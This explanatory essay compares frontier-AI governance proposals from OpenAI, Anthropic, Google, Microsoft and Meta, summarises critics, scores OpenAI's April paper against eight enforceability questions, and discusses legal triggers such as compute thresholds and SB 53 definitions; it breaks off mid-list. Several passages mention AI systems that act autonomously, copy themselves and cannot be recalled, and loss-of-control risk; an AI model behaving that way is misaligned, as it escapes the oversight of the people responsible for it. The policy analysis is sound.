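# Critiques of AI developers' proposals for governing frontier AI: vague ideas and enforceable mechanisms

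## What AI developers have proposed and who criticises it

Since 2023, the companies that build the most capable AI systems have published proposals for how governments should oversee those systems, with at least one each from OpenAI (which makes ChatGPT), Anthropic (which makes Claude), Google, Microsoft and Meta. Most of the proposals address the United States, where all five companies have their headquarters and where Congress has yet to pass a law on the subject.

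A frontier model is an AI model among the most capable of its time. No law can test for that directly, so drafters use two proxies, the size of the developer and the computing power used in training, which is counted in floating-point operations (single steps of arithmetic). Quartz (2026) reported that Anthropic's proposal would cover models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations by companies with more than $500 million in AI revenue or more than $1 billion in AI research spending. Google's *A Pragmatic Approach to AI Governance in America* (2026) starts with a threshold ten times higher, 10²⁶, as a placeholder until someone writes a test of what a model can do.

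Recursive self-improvement means AI systems doing a growing share of the work of building their successors. OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) reported early signs of it in today's systems. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that it was starting to happen across the industry. The fear is that models will improve faster than people can learn to understand or control them.

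The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) is the US Commerce Department's AI testing body. Developers already work with it to evaluate models before release, and OpenAI wants Congress to make it a permanent institution with its own funding.

A federal law can preempt, or displace, state laws on the same subject, which matters here because the states acted first. California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, became law in 2025. In New York, state legislator Alex Bores wrote the RAISE Act, an AI safety and transparency law, and Governor Kathy Hochul signed it. Illinois's SB 315 followed in 2026, and in *Policy on the AI Exponential* Amodei counts it among the transparency bills that Anthropic helped to pass. All three laws require large developers to publish their safety procedures and report serious incidents. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison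 of state and foreign rules up to June 2026 by the Washington think tank CSIS, found that the most demanding state bills had failed, while modest ones that mirror industry practice had passed. So a company that offers to build on the state laws is starting from roughly what it already does.

The White House issued an executive order on advanced AI on 1 June 2026. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) counted two ad hoc government interventions that summer, one over Anthropic's Fable and Mythos models and one over OpenAI's GPT-5.6. In August, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026) wrote that the administration was regularly preventing releases on criteria it had not specified. The companies therefore face government oversight whether or not their proposals are adopted, and those proposals are partly attempts to replace unwritten rules with written ones.

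### The proposals in order of date

- May 2023. In OpenAI's *Governance of superintelligence* (2023), Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever called for an international authority, like the one for nuclear energy, that could inspect systems, require audits and restrict deployment. They also floated a yearly limit on the growth of frontier capabilities.
- 2023. Microsoft's *Governing AI* asked for a new regulator to license both highly capable models and the data centres that train them, as Pielemeier, Kakkar and colleagues (2026), in *How AI Companies Want to Be Governed*, summarise it.
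- 6 April 2026. OpenAI's *Industrial policy for the Intelligence Age* (2026) offered a slate of mostly economic ideas, which the company itself called early and exploratory.
- 2 June 2026. OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, its federal blueprint, would write the shared core of the three state laws into federal law, preempt the states on frontier safety, and have CAISI evaluate the most capable models before release.
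- 10 June 2026. Anthropic's Advanced AI Framework, which came out alongside *Policy on the AI Exponential*, would require outside testing for four catastrophic risks and let the government block a release.
- 25 June 2026. Google's *A Pragmatic Approach* proposed a frontier AI regulatory organization (FARO), a private body that industry would fund and a federal agency would supervise.
- July 2026. The chief executive of Google DeepMind, Demis Hassabis, in *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*, proposed a standards body on the lines of FINRA, the self-regulatory organisation for US stockbrokers. Review would begin as voluntary, up to 30 days before release, and later become a test that a model must pass.
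- August 2026. In *The Future Is for Everyone*, Meta's Mark Zuckerberg rejected review before release and offered the government access to models during training instead.
- September 2026. Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier* set out a three-step plan for slowing the growth of AI capabilities, beginning with evaluators who work inside each company.
- November 2026. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, outlined five principles for legislation, among them a speed limit on recursive self-improvement.

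OpenAI and Anthropic have moved in opposite directions along this list. In 2023 OpenAI proposed an authority that could restrict deployment, but its 2026 blueprint leaves every release decision with the developer. The two positions are technically compatible, since the 2023 proposal concerned future systems far more capable than those of its day and exempted lesser systems from licences and audits. Anthropic started with weaker proposals. *AI companies policy advocacy* (2025), a review on the forum LessWrong, judged its recommendations better for safety than its competitors' but complained that they included no real regulation. Nine months later Anthropic asked for a government power to block deployment. Amodei says that in 2023 and 2024 nobody knew what form the risks would take, so early rules might have produced paperwork and missed the danger. He says that Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic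 model with serious implications for cybersecurity, changed that.

### Where five companies differ

Pielemeier and colleagues set the five companies' positions side by side in November 2026. This table condenses their findings on three points.

| Company | Blocking a release | Outside audits | State law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | A new agency could block a model that poses a significant risk of catastrophic harm | The most detail on assessors' independence, including random assignment | Against preemption unless the federal law meets or exceeds Anthropic's own proposal |
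| OpenAI | CAISI becomes the central testing body; no stated position on halting releases | One of three things every state law should require | State laws as a bridge to a national standard; states keep child safety, energy and education |
| Google | Developers certify themselves to FARO; no discretionary government power to block | Annual, by established audit firms, at first only on whether a company followed its own process | Federal lead on national security; no explicit position on preemption |
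| Microsoft | A regulator licenses models for deployment | Testing as part of the licence, with no separate audit regime | Criticises the current patchwork of rules |
| Meta | Rejects review before release | None mentioned | None recorded |

The OpenAI row needs correcting. Pielemeier and colleagues found nothing on halting releases in the company's policy agenda or an essay by its global affairs chief, Chris Lehane, but the June blueprint addresses the issue directly. It says CAISI's role should be to evaluate and recommend, "not to approve or block deployments", and that a developer could release its model without penalty if CAISI missed its deadline. The blueprint also calls for Congress to preempt state frontier-safety laws once the federal framework is in place.

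Microsoft's row may be out of date, because it rests on a document three years older than the rest. Fortune (2026) reported in July that Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, had endorsed Hassabis's standards body, which is a much lighter arrangement than licensing, at least in its voluntary phase. Google's row doesn't show that Google has been unclear about whether a company could decline an audit. The company's paper models FARO on bodies that write and enforce binding rules for their members, but when Google's president of global affairs, Kent Walker (2026), introduced the proposal, he spoke of "independent, voluntary audits".

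Axios concluded in July that Amodei, Altman and Hassabis basically agreed on a framework, including bodies that could limit access to systems they judged too dangerous. That seems right about outside testing, but it is hard to reconcile with OpenAI's blueprint for what happens after a model fails the test. This is the most consequential disagreement. If a developer had spent heavily on a model that then got a bad evaluation, Anthropic's scheme would require it to hold the model back if the government ordered it to, while OpenAI's would require it to publish the findings and say how it had responded.

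### The critics and their main complaints

People who work on catastrophic risk mostly find the proposals too weak. ARI judges developers by whether their safety practices adequately address the risks, so a company could publish a thin safety plan, follow it fully and still fail. Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, complained that Amodei asserts without argument that AI will turn out well if everyone does their job. But these critics also praise some of the proposals. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode AI told Goldman (2026), in *Sam Altman says AI superintelligence is so big*, that OpenAI's April paper was a real improvement on earlier documents and that its suggestions on auditing and incident reporting were good. He wanted the company's executives to stop funding campaigns against politicians who push the same policies.

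Scholars and journalists concerned with corporate accountability look first at who wrote a proposal, rather than at what it says. They call the problem regulatory capture, which Wei, Ezell and colleagues describe in *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?* as industry co-opting regulation to put private welfare ahead of public welfare. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Dave Karpf (2026) agreed with Amodei that commercial racing makes the dangers worse, but asked why the industry should police itself and pointed out that Amodei's company was winning the race. Brian Merchant (2026), in *We cannot under any circumstances let AI firms govern the future*, urged readers to reject all the firms' plans, including a bill that Anthropic was circulating in Congress. Lucia Velasco, an economist at the Inter-American Development Bank, was milder about OpenAI's April paper. She told Goldman that OpenAI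 was the most interested party in the conversation, and that people should not dismiss the document for that reason but should make sure the conversation does not end with OpenAI.

Some of the same critics object to what the proposals leave out. Google's paper proposes a special regulator for frontier models and mostly existing law for all other AI. Gregory Gondwe argued in Tech Policy Press that making this division is an exercise of power, because whoever sorts the harms decides which ones lawmakers will treat as urgent. Harms that people already suffer from ordinary products fall into the "familiar" category. The paper does address some of these, for example by proposing rules on children's use of chatbots.

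Free-market critics worry about the state, incumbent companies, or both. *A simple model of AI governance* (2026), a short post on the economics blog Marginal Revolution, clearly states the worry about the state. Its author trusts private AI companies more than any administration, but expects a government that feels shut out to seize the whole industry, and so would grant it "some control, and the feeling of control, but not too much control". Amodei accepts part of the underlying argument when he cites the Hayekian point that regulators often lack the information to make good decisions.

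The worry about incumbents crosses party lines. VandeHei and Allen (2026), in *Top AI builders are telling us plainly*, reported that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all called for strict limits on the same day. Political Wire's *AI Giants Beg for New Regulations* (2026) added that perhaps they just wanted to cement their position and block new competitors. At the conservative *National Review*, Eva Terry (2026), in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*, described a chilly reception for Amodei's ideas outside his own company. The companies answer that small firms fall below the thresholds. Hassabis would exempt start-ups and universities whose models are not at the frontier, and Anthropic's revenue and spending tests have a similar effect. These exemptions answer the simple charge that the rules would shut out every small firm, but they do less for a well-funded challenger,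 which would meet the full cost of compliance just as it became a serious rival.

The last group of critics is competitors. Pielemeier and colleagues cite the AI developer Cohere among those pushing back, in a post about who gets to define the rules. Meta is the largest dissenter. Zuckerberg's August essay, which CBS News' *5 takeaways from Zuckerberg's essay on his vision for superintelligence* quotes, argued for sharing superintelligence "with as many people and businesses as possible", and he warned that the United States could lose its lead if a release were delayed by even a month. In September, he disclosed that Meta had held back its own Muse model for months, according to Business Times' *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse for Months* (2026). He can defend both statements, because he argues that companies already have strong commercial and legal reasons to make their systems safe.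 But Meta's delay undercuts his warning about the effect of waiting a month.

Amodei wants dangerous releases "blocked or reversed", but developers of open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, cannot reverse a release once the weights are on other people's machines. Dangerous open models would therefore have to be blocked before release. Hassabis would apply his framework to both open and closed models and put open-source representatives on the board.

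### Vague, weak, or about the wrong thing

Critics often treat three complaints as one, though each needs a different fix. One complaint is vagueness. Soribel Feliz, a former AI policy adviser in the US Senate, told Goldman that the ideas in OpenAI's April paper were not wrong, and that the problem was "the gap between naming the solutions and building real mechanisms". A named idea is a policy that a text mentions, such as an audit, a fund or a standards body, without the parts needed to run it. A mechanism specifies who bears the duty, what triggers it, what is measured, who checks, what happens after a breach, and which legal authority and budget support it.

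Fatima Faisal Khan (2026) reviewed each provision of OpenAI's June blueprint for the Institute for Security + Technology, a think tank, and found the same gap in a far more detailed document. The evaluation, whistleblower and liability provisions all depend on the phrase "severe risk", which OpenAI does not define. OpenAI says in the blueprint that it meant to offer guiding principles and expects policymakers, industry and technical experts to refine the details. Anthropic (2026) similarly says that it is more confident about some parts of its own framework than others. These caveats are reasonable for an initial proposal, but Khan objects that OpenAI specifies the preemption of state laws much more fully than the measurements and institutions that are supposed to replace them.

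A text can also be clear and require very little. OpenAI states plainly that CAISI may not block a deployment, and defining the terms further would not give CAISI that power. OpenAI thinks a young agency should build expertise before it takes on more authority, and it prefers many sources of evaluation to a single gatekeeper. Critics who want CAISI to have a veto have to answer those reasons, which they can't do by calling the passage vague.

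Specific rules can also weaken a proposal. Google's rules for audits are among the most specific in its paper. Auditors would see a predefined set of documents, the company could address the findings before the report became final, and the final report would go to FARO in confidence. Google defends these terms as protection for trade secrets and sensitive security findings, which are real concerns, but the terms also mean that the public might never learn that an auditor had found anything. Hassabis's essay has the opposite problem. It would eventually require a frontier model to pass an assessment before entering the US market, which is stronger than anything in OpenAI's blueprint or Google's paper. But the requirement takes effect only once the assessment has proved "effective and robust", and the essay names nobody to decide when that has happened. If critics call both texts vague, Google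 can respond by adding more procedural detail without conceding anything.

The complaint that a proposal deals with secondary matters is harder to settle, because critics disagree about which matters are secondary. To someone worried about losing control of AI, the public wealth funds and shorter workweeks in OpenAI's April paper are a distraction. Gondwe has nearly the opposite objection to Google's scheme, that it reserves its special regulator for frontier models. Google answers that widely used AI and frontier models pose different risks and need different regulatory regimes, and its paper gives six headings to the former and three to the latter. Even if a proposal defined every term and carried real penalties, a critic could still reasonably say that Congress should spend its time on something else.

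## Separating stated aims from working rules

Vagueness is the easiest of these complaints to check, because a reader can do it without deciding how dangerous AI is or which problems matter most. The check is a set of eight questions for each item in a proposal:

1. Who must act?
2. What must they do?
3. What triggers the duty?
4. How would anyone measure it?
5. Who checks?
6. Who can stop the activity?
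7. What follows a breach?
8. Which legal authority and budget support it?

"Companies should report serious AI incidents" answers the first two questions and suggests an answer to the third. An invented rule that answers all eight might read as follows. The developer of a frontier model must tell CAISI within three days if its logs show that the model entered a computer system without permission. CAISI inspects the logs and can suspend the model in the meantime. A developer that reports late pays 1% of its annual revenue, and the Act that creates the duty also funds CAISI's inspectors. People could object to each of these details, which helps explain why early proposals leave them out.

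The number of answers is only a rough guide to a proposal's quality, since the answers depend on each other. A fine does nothing if nobody looks for breaches, and a duty that applies to "highly capable" models can't take effect until someone decides how to measure capability. Some gaps also matter more than others. A retirement account works without an emergency power to halt it, but a plan for containing a runaway AI system is not much use without such a power.

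### Scoring OpenAI's April paper

Soribel Feliz had OpenAI's *Industrial policy for the Intelligence Age* in mind when she complained about naming solutions without building mechanisms, so it is a good paper to test the questions on. The 13-page paper is about preparing for superintelligence, AI that outperforms the smartest humans. It has twenty ideas, eleven on the economy and nine on what OpenAI calls a resilient society, which covers safety and oversight.

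The scores below are based on OpenAI's own summary, *20 Ideas for AI-Era Industrial Policy*, and on passages of the paper that journalists and critics quoted. Any identifiable answer counts, however loose.

| Item | Questions answered | Score out of 8 |
|---|---|---|
| Public wealth fund | Who: policymakers and AI companies together. What: create a national fund that gives citizens a stake in AI-driven growth | 2 |
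| Shorter working week | Who: employers and unions. What: pilot a 32-hour week with no loss of pay. Trigger: AI cuts routine work and costs. Measure: output and service hold steady | 4 |
| Adaptive safety nets | Who: existing public programmes. What: temporary cash, training and wage insurance. Trigger: disruption passes preset thresholds. Measure: unemployment and displacement figures | 4 |
| Grid expansion | Who: public-private partnerships. What: finance and build energy infrastructure. Trigger: for transmission lines, the national interest. Authority and budget: a narrow federal power, tax credits and subsidies | 4 |
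| Auditing | Who: developers of a narrow set of highly capable models. What: audits before and after deployment. Trigger: national security risk. Checker: a network of auditors | 4 |
| Incident reporting | Who: companies. What: share information with authorities. Trigger: a failure, misuse or near miss | 3 |
| Model-containment playbooks | Who: the US government. What: write coordinated response plans. Trigger: a dangerous system is already out in the world | 3 |
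| Corporate governance | Who: frontier AI companies. What: adopt structures that build in accountability to the public | 2 |

No item scores above four, and none specifies who could stop an activity or what would happen after a breach. Stricter marking would lower the scores further. Auditing, for example, would lose credit for its trigger because the standards for deciding which models pose a national security risk don't exist yet.

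The scores also don't measure whether a proposal requires anyone to act. The shorter working week scores as high as any item in the table, but OpenAI only wants to "incentivize" employers and unions to try it. Nemitz (2026), in *The Doublespeak in OpenAI's 'Industrial Policy for the Intelligence Age'*, contrasts this with the 35-hour week in the German car industry, which rests on binding agreements between unions and employers. The first question includes the word "must" for this reason, and on a strict reading hardly any item in OpenAI's paper would pass it.

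OpenAI's adaptive safety net comes closest to a working rule. It is what economists call an automatic stabiliser, meaning that spending rises when conditions worsen, without a new vote in Congress. The essay *No "New Deal" for OpenAI* praises the idea but objects that OpenAI proposes no metrics or thresholds and doesn't say who would pay for the extra spending. The objection about metrics is slightly overstated, since Research Live's *OpenAI encourages employers to convert AI efficiency gains into employee benefits* quotes the paper as naming unemployment rates and indicators of displacement by region or industry. But the proposal does lack thresholds and a source of funding. It also has no way to settle the dispute the essay predicts, in which industry representatives call the job losses temporary and the figures misleading.

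Grid expansion is the only one of OpenAI's items that comes with a legal authority and ways to pay for it. *No "New Deal" for OpenAI* points out that OpenAI needs the electricity itself. A more innocent explanation is that governments have long subsidised power infrastructure, so the tools already have names. But the same is true of taxes, and OpenAI's item on taxes lists several kinds that policymakers "could" raise without suggesting a rate for any.

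Containment has the most serious gap. According to Cryptopolitan's *The Company Building Superintelligence Just Warned About It*, OpenAI is concerned about dangerous systems that "cannot simply be recalled" because they act autonomously and can copy themselves. SiliconANGLE (2026) reports that OpenAI wants the government to develop coordinated playbooks for that situation. A playbook helps when everyone agrees there is an emergency. If the developer thought its system was safe and the government disagreed, someone would need the authority to decide. *Policy Analysis*, an online critique of the paper, finds no proposal for the government to act without the company's cooperation.

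Other people had already drafted much of the text for auditing and incident reporting when OpenAI published its paper. California's SB 53 already required large developers to report serious incidents, although OpenAI's proposal is wider because it includes near misses. Salvaggio (2026), in *OpenAI's New 'Industrial Policy for the Intelligence Age' is a Policymercial*, adds that SB 1047, a California bill vetoed in 2024 after OpenAI lobbied against it, contained third-party audits and incident reporting. OpenAI could therefore have answered more of the eight questions by pointing to existing text and saying what it would change.

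### A fuller version of the wealth fund

OpenAI proposes a public wealth fund but says that policymakers and AI companies should work out together how to seed it. The well-known funds of this kind have their source of money set in law. *No "New Deal" for OpenAI* notes that Norway taxes oil at about 78% and that Alaska's constitution dedicates 25% of mineral royalties to its fund. The essay also notes that President Trump had ordered a plan for a national wealth fund in February 2025, and that OpenAI's paper makes no use of it.

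In June, Senator Bernie Sanders introduced the American AI Sovereign Wealth Fund Act, which would give Americans 50% ownership of the biggest AI companies (Fortune, 2026). His office values the fund at $7 trillion and says a 5% annual dividend could pay everyone in the country more than $1,000 (*Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund*). The arithmetic works at current share prices, but investors would probably pay less for these companies once they expected the government to take half, so the estimate is likely too high.

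Altman has since suggested giving the US government a 5% stake in OpenAI, according to a *Financial Times* report cited in Blueprint for Free Speech's *How public good can trump private profit*. Searchlight Institute's *Will OpenAI keep its promise to 'Keep People First?'* put the company's value in April at $852 billion. At that valuation, the stake would be worth about $43 billion, and a 5% annual dividend on it would pay roughly six dollars per American. Comparing this with Sanders's bill is a bit unfair, since the bill covers several companies and Altman was speaking for one. Still, "a stake in AI-driven economic growth" could describe either plan, and a voter would want to know which one OpenAI meant.

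A detailed plan isn't necessarily a good one. In July, Fortune (2026) listed questions that any such fund would have to answer, including who picks the companies and what happens if their shares fall. A commentary from the Hoover Institution argues that accumulating public wealth is the easier part, and that the central challenge is designing institutions that can manage it without political interference. Prospect raises the problem of how the government could responsibly regulate a field it has invested in. People can take these arguments much further with Sanders's bill than with OpenAI's version, because the bill commits to specifics.

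### How critics received the paper

Feliz gave OpenAI credit for putting the ideas on paper and agreed that American institutions are falling behind, but it bothered her how little had changed. She told Goldman that she had worked in the Senate in 2023 and 2024, when it held nine sessions on AI policy, and that "all of this was already said, all of it". The passages on worker voice and public-private partnerships reminded her of reports by UNESCO and the OECD. *No "New Deal" for OpenAI* goes further and claims that every proposal matches a bill that has already failed in Congress. That sounds too sweeping for containment playbooks, but it fits portable benefits (health and retirement accounts that follow a worker between jobs), which Senator Mark Warner put into a bill in 2019.

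Anton Leicht, a visiting scholar at the Carnegie Endowment, starts from the view that if the ideas are old, they lack votes and money, and describing them again supplies neither. He wrote on X that they would change society fundamentally, would be politically difficult to enact, and won't simply emerge as an "organic alternative". He concluded that "this is comms work to provide cover for regulatory nihilism." He seems to mean that a company can look constructive by endorsing enormous reforms that no legislature is about to pass, while avoiding smaller rules that might pass. He thought a better version would put the industry's lobbying skill and political money behind the agenda.

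Leicht's charge is about motive, so the paper can't prove or disprove it. OpenAI's next steps are better evidence, though mixed. Within two months, the company's federal blueprint had turned auditing and incident reporting into parts of a proposed national framework, which doesn't look like nihilism. But that blueprint deals with frontier safety, while the difficult reforms Leicht had in mind were mostly economic.

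Lucia Velasco's objection applies even if OpenAI has the best motives. She said the company's proposals shape an environment in which it "operates with significant freedom under constraints it has largely helped define". She did agree with OpenAI that most governments wrongly treat AI as a technology problem when it is a structural economic shift.

Free-market critics dislike the ideas themselves. *Sam Altman's (Not So) New Deal for Superintelligent AI* (Nicastro, 2026) praises the deregulatory parts and calls the rest old and failed. The Competitive Enterprise Institute's *Welcome to the Machine* argues that the New Deal policies OpenAI admires entrenched bureaucracy and distorted markets. These critics would have liked OpenAI's wealth fund less if it had come with a budget and an enforcement arm. The eight questions can't settle that disagreement because they only test whether a rule would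 work as written.

### The charge that it dwells on secondary matters

Several critics think OpenAI chose the wrong subjects. Salvaggio argues in Tech Policy Press that the paper sidesteps criticism of OpenAI's present systems by shifting the conversation to "imaginary problems" that would arise only in a future of vast abundance. He adds that reaching that future requires the infrastructure OpenAI sells.

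His clearest example is the item on "AI-first entrepreneurs", which would help workers start businesses that run on AI. Salvaggio finds no stated role in it for state or federal government and calls it "a product pitch, not a policy". He has a similar complaint about the "Right to AI", under which governments might subsidise access to the kind of product OpenAI makes. The matters that he thinks deserve attention exist already, such as lawsuits by journalists and authors and the burden that data centres place on the communities around them. Nemitz lists antitrust enforcement, data privacy and disclosure of data centres' energy and water use as missing. (OpenAI does mention privacy in its item on verifying AI outputs, but only as something to preserve along the way.)

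*No "New Deal" for OpenAI* argues that OpenAI's proposal to have workers steer AI towards dangerous, repetitive or exhausting tasks does not address people's fear of losing work they value and are good at. It also describes portable benefits as a fine idea, but unrelated to the current situation.

One test of Salvaggio's version is whether each item would apply to AI products already on sale. Incident reporting would, since today's products fail and people misuse them. The safety net would respond to job losses whenever they came. Auditing fits his description much better, because OpenAI's summary describes preparing "for a future where" some models require audits, which postpones the requirement itself. Containment playbooks also address something that may not have happened yet, but that would be an odd reason to criticise an emergency plan. "Imaginary" has become a less accurate word for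 the safety items, since the US government was intervening over particular frontier models by that summer.

The charge is strongest against the entrepreneurship item, which obviously benefits OpenAI but gives the government no clear job. It is weak against the wealth fund and the safety net, which critics call distractions mainly because their own priorities differ. Someone who expects mass unemployment within a few years could reasonably make both top priorities.

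### Whether the test is fair to a discussion paper

OpenAI presented the paper as a set of exploratory ideas, not as a bill, and invited people to refine them, challenge them or choose among them through the democratic process. Altman told Axios that the paper was a starting point and not a prescription, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI calls for robot taxes, a public wealth fund* (2026).

Some readers thought it did that job well. Nathan Calvin, who has accused OpenAI of intimidating its critics, still preferred it to the company's earlier documents, which he called "even more floaty and high-level". Noema's *OpenAI Proposes A 'Social Contract' For The Intelligence Age* described it as more visionary and comprehensive than anything public bodies had produced. Searchlight Institute called the framework "very general" but said it had a solid foundation of redistributive ideas.

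There is also a decent argument that OpenAI should leave some details unspecified. If the worry is that the party with the most at stake is writing its own constraints, a paper that set every threshold and penalty would have made that problem worse. Critics can't easily demand that OpenAI both supply all the details and stop writing the rules.

That defence doesn't cover OpenAI's own conduct. Without a statute, the company could still say what it would pay into a wealth fund and publish its own near misses. Salvaggio makes this point about the proposal to give the public structured ways to help decide how AI systems behave, writing that OpenAI "could implement this tomorrow". The paper's only offer of money is a pilot programme of fellowships and research grants worth up to $100,000, plus up to $1 million in credits for using OpenAI's models. *No "New Deal" for OpenAI* compares that with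 the company's annualised revenue of $25 billion.

An agenda-setting paper should be held to a lower standard than a statute, but a higher one than the label "exploratory" implies. It should specify who should act and what they should do, where the money might come from, and what the company will do before any law exists. OpenAI's paper mostly specifies who should act and what they should do. It does badly on funding, except in the grid item, and worse on the company's own commitments.

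The allowance for vagueness in early proposals should also shrink with time, because a company can't call an idea early indefinitely. Incident reporting has progressed, and OpenAI later urged Congress to pass clear rules on it before adjourning. Containment playbooks have progressed much less, and OpenAI's public policy agenda still describes them as something policymakers "should begin considering".

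### What OpenAI did with the feedback

OpenAI set up an email address for comments and promised discussions at a new workshop in Washington from May. On 9 June, about nine weeks after publishing the paper, OpenAI announced that it had received more than 400 responses, had stopped taking submissions by email and was reviewing potential grant recipients. The announcement doesn't describe the suggestions or name any idea that OpenAI changed as a result. Some responses may have influenced the federal blueprint, which had come out a week earlier, but the announcement doesn't mention any connection.

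The OpenAI Foundation's *Economic Futures in the Age of AI* has separately invited people to describe what they see happening in their work and communities, as an early step towards "broader channels for collective input". Neither exercise binds OpenAI to anything. A federal agency proposing a regulation generally has to take public comments and answer the significant ones when it issues the final rule. OpenAI had no such duty, and the people who wrote in cannot tell from its June notice whether their comments made any difference.

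## Defining the risks, thresholds and incidents that trigger a duty

A trigger is the condition that makes a legal duty apply, such as training a model above a certain size or discovering that a model has broken into someone's computer. If people can't tell whether the condition has been met, they can't enforce the duty, however strict the rest of the law is. Suppose Congress required companies to report "severe" risks, and one company found that its new model was good at hacking into banks. The company could decide in good faith that the risk was serious but not severe. To punish it, an agency would have to persuade a court to interpret "severe" more broadly, and US courts are reluctant to penalise anyone under a law that didn't give fair warning of what it required.

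OpenAI's June blueprint has this problem wherever it uses the phrase "severe risk" without defining it, and the problem is probably worst in its whistleblower provision. The provision would protect employees who report "severe risks, safety failures, critical safety incidents, or violations of law", but Khan points out that these categories are too imprecise for a retaliation case. An engineer fired after reporting a worrying test result would have to show that her concern fell into one of these four categories, and only "violations of law" has a settled meaning. If a lawyer couldn't tell her beforehand whether she was protected, she would have good reason to keep quiet.

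OpenAI's blueprint lists five areas of risk: cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, misalignment and recursive self-improvement. But it doesn't define the level at which a risk in one of those areas becomes severe. OpenAI wants Congress to build on the three state laws, so Congress could borrow California's definition, although the blueprint doesn't say whether it should.

Even if these risks were defined, they would still be hard to measure. OpenAI concedes that policymakers lack "reliable ways to measure progress" towards recursive self-improvement, and proposes that CAISI develop them. Khan adds that loss of control has no accepted measure either, and that even tests for cyber and weapons capabilities lack agreed methods. She concludes that an obligation to monitor something the field can't yet define cannot bind anyone, which is slightly too strong. Congress could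 require a company to hand over particular records, such as the share of its research code that AI wrote, without deciding what share is dangerous. But it couldn't sensibly attach a consequence to the figure until someone had decided that.

### The cyber-incident law that is still waiting for its trigger

Khan's precedent is the Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act of 2022 (CIRCIA). The statute requires a covered company to report a covered cyber incident within 72 hours and a ransom payment within 24 hours. But Congress left the definition of "covered", for both companies and incidents, largely to the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA).

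CISA proposed its definitions in April 2024. An incident would count if it caused any of four things:

- a substantial loss of confidentiality, integrity or availability
- a serious effect on safety and resilience
- a significant disruption to operations
- a significant compromise through a third party

Companies and trade groups submitted hundreds of comments. *CISA Town Halls Signal Key Cyber Rule Changes Ahead* (Fein, Skeath and Leslie, 2026) reports that several speakers at further CISA meetings in June 2026 warned that the standard would overwhelm the agency with low-value reports. CISA repeatedly asked them for specific wording and objective criteria. The regulation had kept the statute's vagueness by relying on the words "substantial", "serious" and "significant".

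The rule is still not in force. Mascellino (2026) reports in *CISA Expands Incident Reporting Form While CIRCIA Mandate Waits* that CISA missed its statutory deadline of October 2025, and that the final version, sent to the White House on 1 October 2026, was still pending there on 10 November. The law firm Wiley noted in *Last Call for Public Comment on DHS Cyber Incident Reporting Rules* that the text of the final version wasn't public. For now, only federal civilian agencies have to report incidents to CISA, so more than four years after Congress passed the law, it still doesn't require a power company to report a cyberattack.

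CIRCIA is an imperfect parallel for AI. It applies to 16 sectors of the economy, and much of the dispute has been about which companies it should cover. A frontier AI law would currently apply to about five developers, which ought to make agreement easier. But those developers have good lawyers and a lot at stake, and CIRCIA's drafters had an easier subject because people had been responding to cyberattacks for decades.

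### Compute, size, capability and harm

Drafters of AI laws mostly choose among four kinds of trigger. California's SB 53 provides useful criteria for comparing them. When the state's Department of Technology reviews who the act covers, it must consider whether developers can work out before training if the law will apply to them, how simple the calculation is, and whether outsiders can check it.

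Developers can tell in advance whether a model will cross a training-compute threshold, because they plan their computing budgets months ahead and can compare them with a number. California's SB 53 sets the threshold at 10²⁶ operations, including later fine-tuning, while Anthropic proposes 10²⁵. A model trained with 5 × 10²⁵ operations would therefore fall under Anthropic's framework but not under SB 53. Outsiders would have more trouble checking how much compute was used, because the developer holds the records.

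The bigger weakness is that compute only approximates danger. Anthropic says the compute needed to train a dangerous model may fall over time, in which case a fixed threshold would miss more and more dangerous models. A small model trained on a large model's outputs may also inherit much of the large model's ability, but SB 53's formula counts only the compute used to train and modify the small model itself.

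Company size is easier to check, at least for firms that publish accounts. A size threshold is meant to spare small developers, and it gives a regulator almost no information about the model. The way size is measured also affects which developers are covered. SB 53's heavier duties apply to a frontier developer that, together with its affiliates, had more than $500 million in gross revenue in the previous year. Anthropic's proposal would count only revenue from AI, but it would also cover a developer that spends more than $1 billion a year on AI research. A well-funded laboratory with nothing on sale could therefore be exempt from California's duty to publish a safety framework and still fall under Anthropic's proposal.

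PPC Land's *Anthropic proposes new transparency framework for frontier AI models* reported an earlier version of the proposal with a revenue cutoff of around $100 million. Anthropic later raised the cutoff to $500 million, which relieved smaller rivals and matched California's figure. Anthropic can't have made the change to exempt itself, since its revenue is far above both cutoffs.

Tested capability is the trigger most closely connected to the danger. A law could set extra security requirements for any model that, in a standard test, can carry out a certain kind of cyberattack without help. But a developer can't know the result before training. Someone also has to write the test, and a company might deliberately get a low score by making little effort to bring out what the model can do. Anthropic treats a capability threshold as something to add later. OpenAI's blueprint would require periodic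 outside assessments for developers "above specified capability thresholds", but it doesn't specify any.

Companies already sort their models by capability for their own purposes. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, written to meet legal requirements, notes that the company's internal Preparedness Framework doesn't depend on legal compute thresholds and may define catastrophic risk differently. This is some evidence that capability triggers are workable, but it also means that the two documents could classify the same model differently.

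A sensible combination would use compute as a simple first filter and capability as the second. Every model above the compute threshold would be tested, and the heavier duties would depend on the result. Developers would know in advance that they faced a test, and models that proved harmless would escape most of the burden. This approach would still miss dangerous models below the threshold, which would have to be lowered repeatedly as training became more efficient.

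Harm, the last of the four, is what the public cares about most, and courts can count it. But a duty triggered by harm may take effect only after people have died, and California's act shows how this happens.

### What counts as a catastrophe in California

AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), a database copy of the act, gives the definitions in full. A catastrophic risk is "a foreseeable and material risk" that a developer's work on a frontier model, or its use or storage of one, will "materially contribute" to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. The alternative is more than $1 billion in property damage or loss. Either way, the harm must come from "a single incident" in which the model does one of three things:

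- gives expert-level help in making or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
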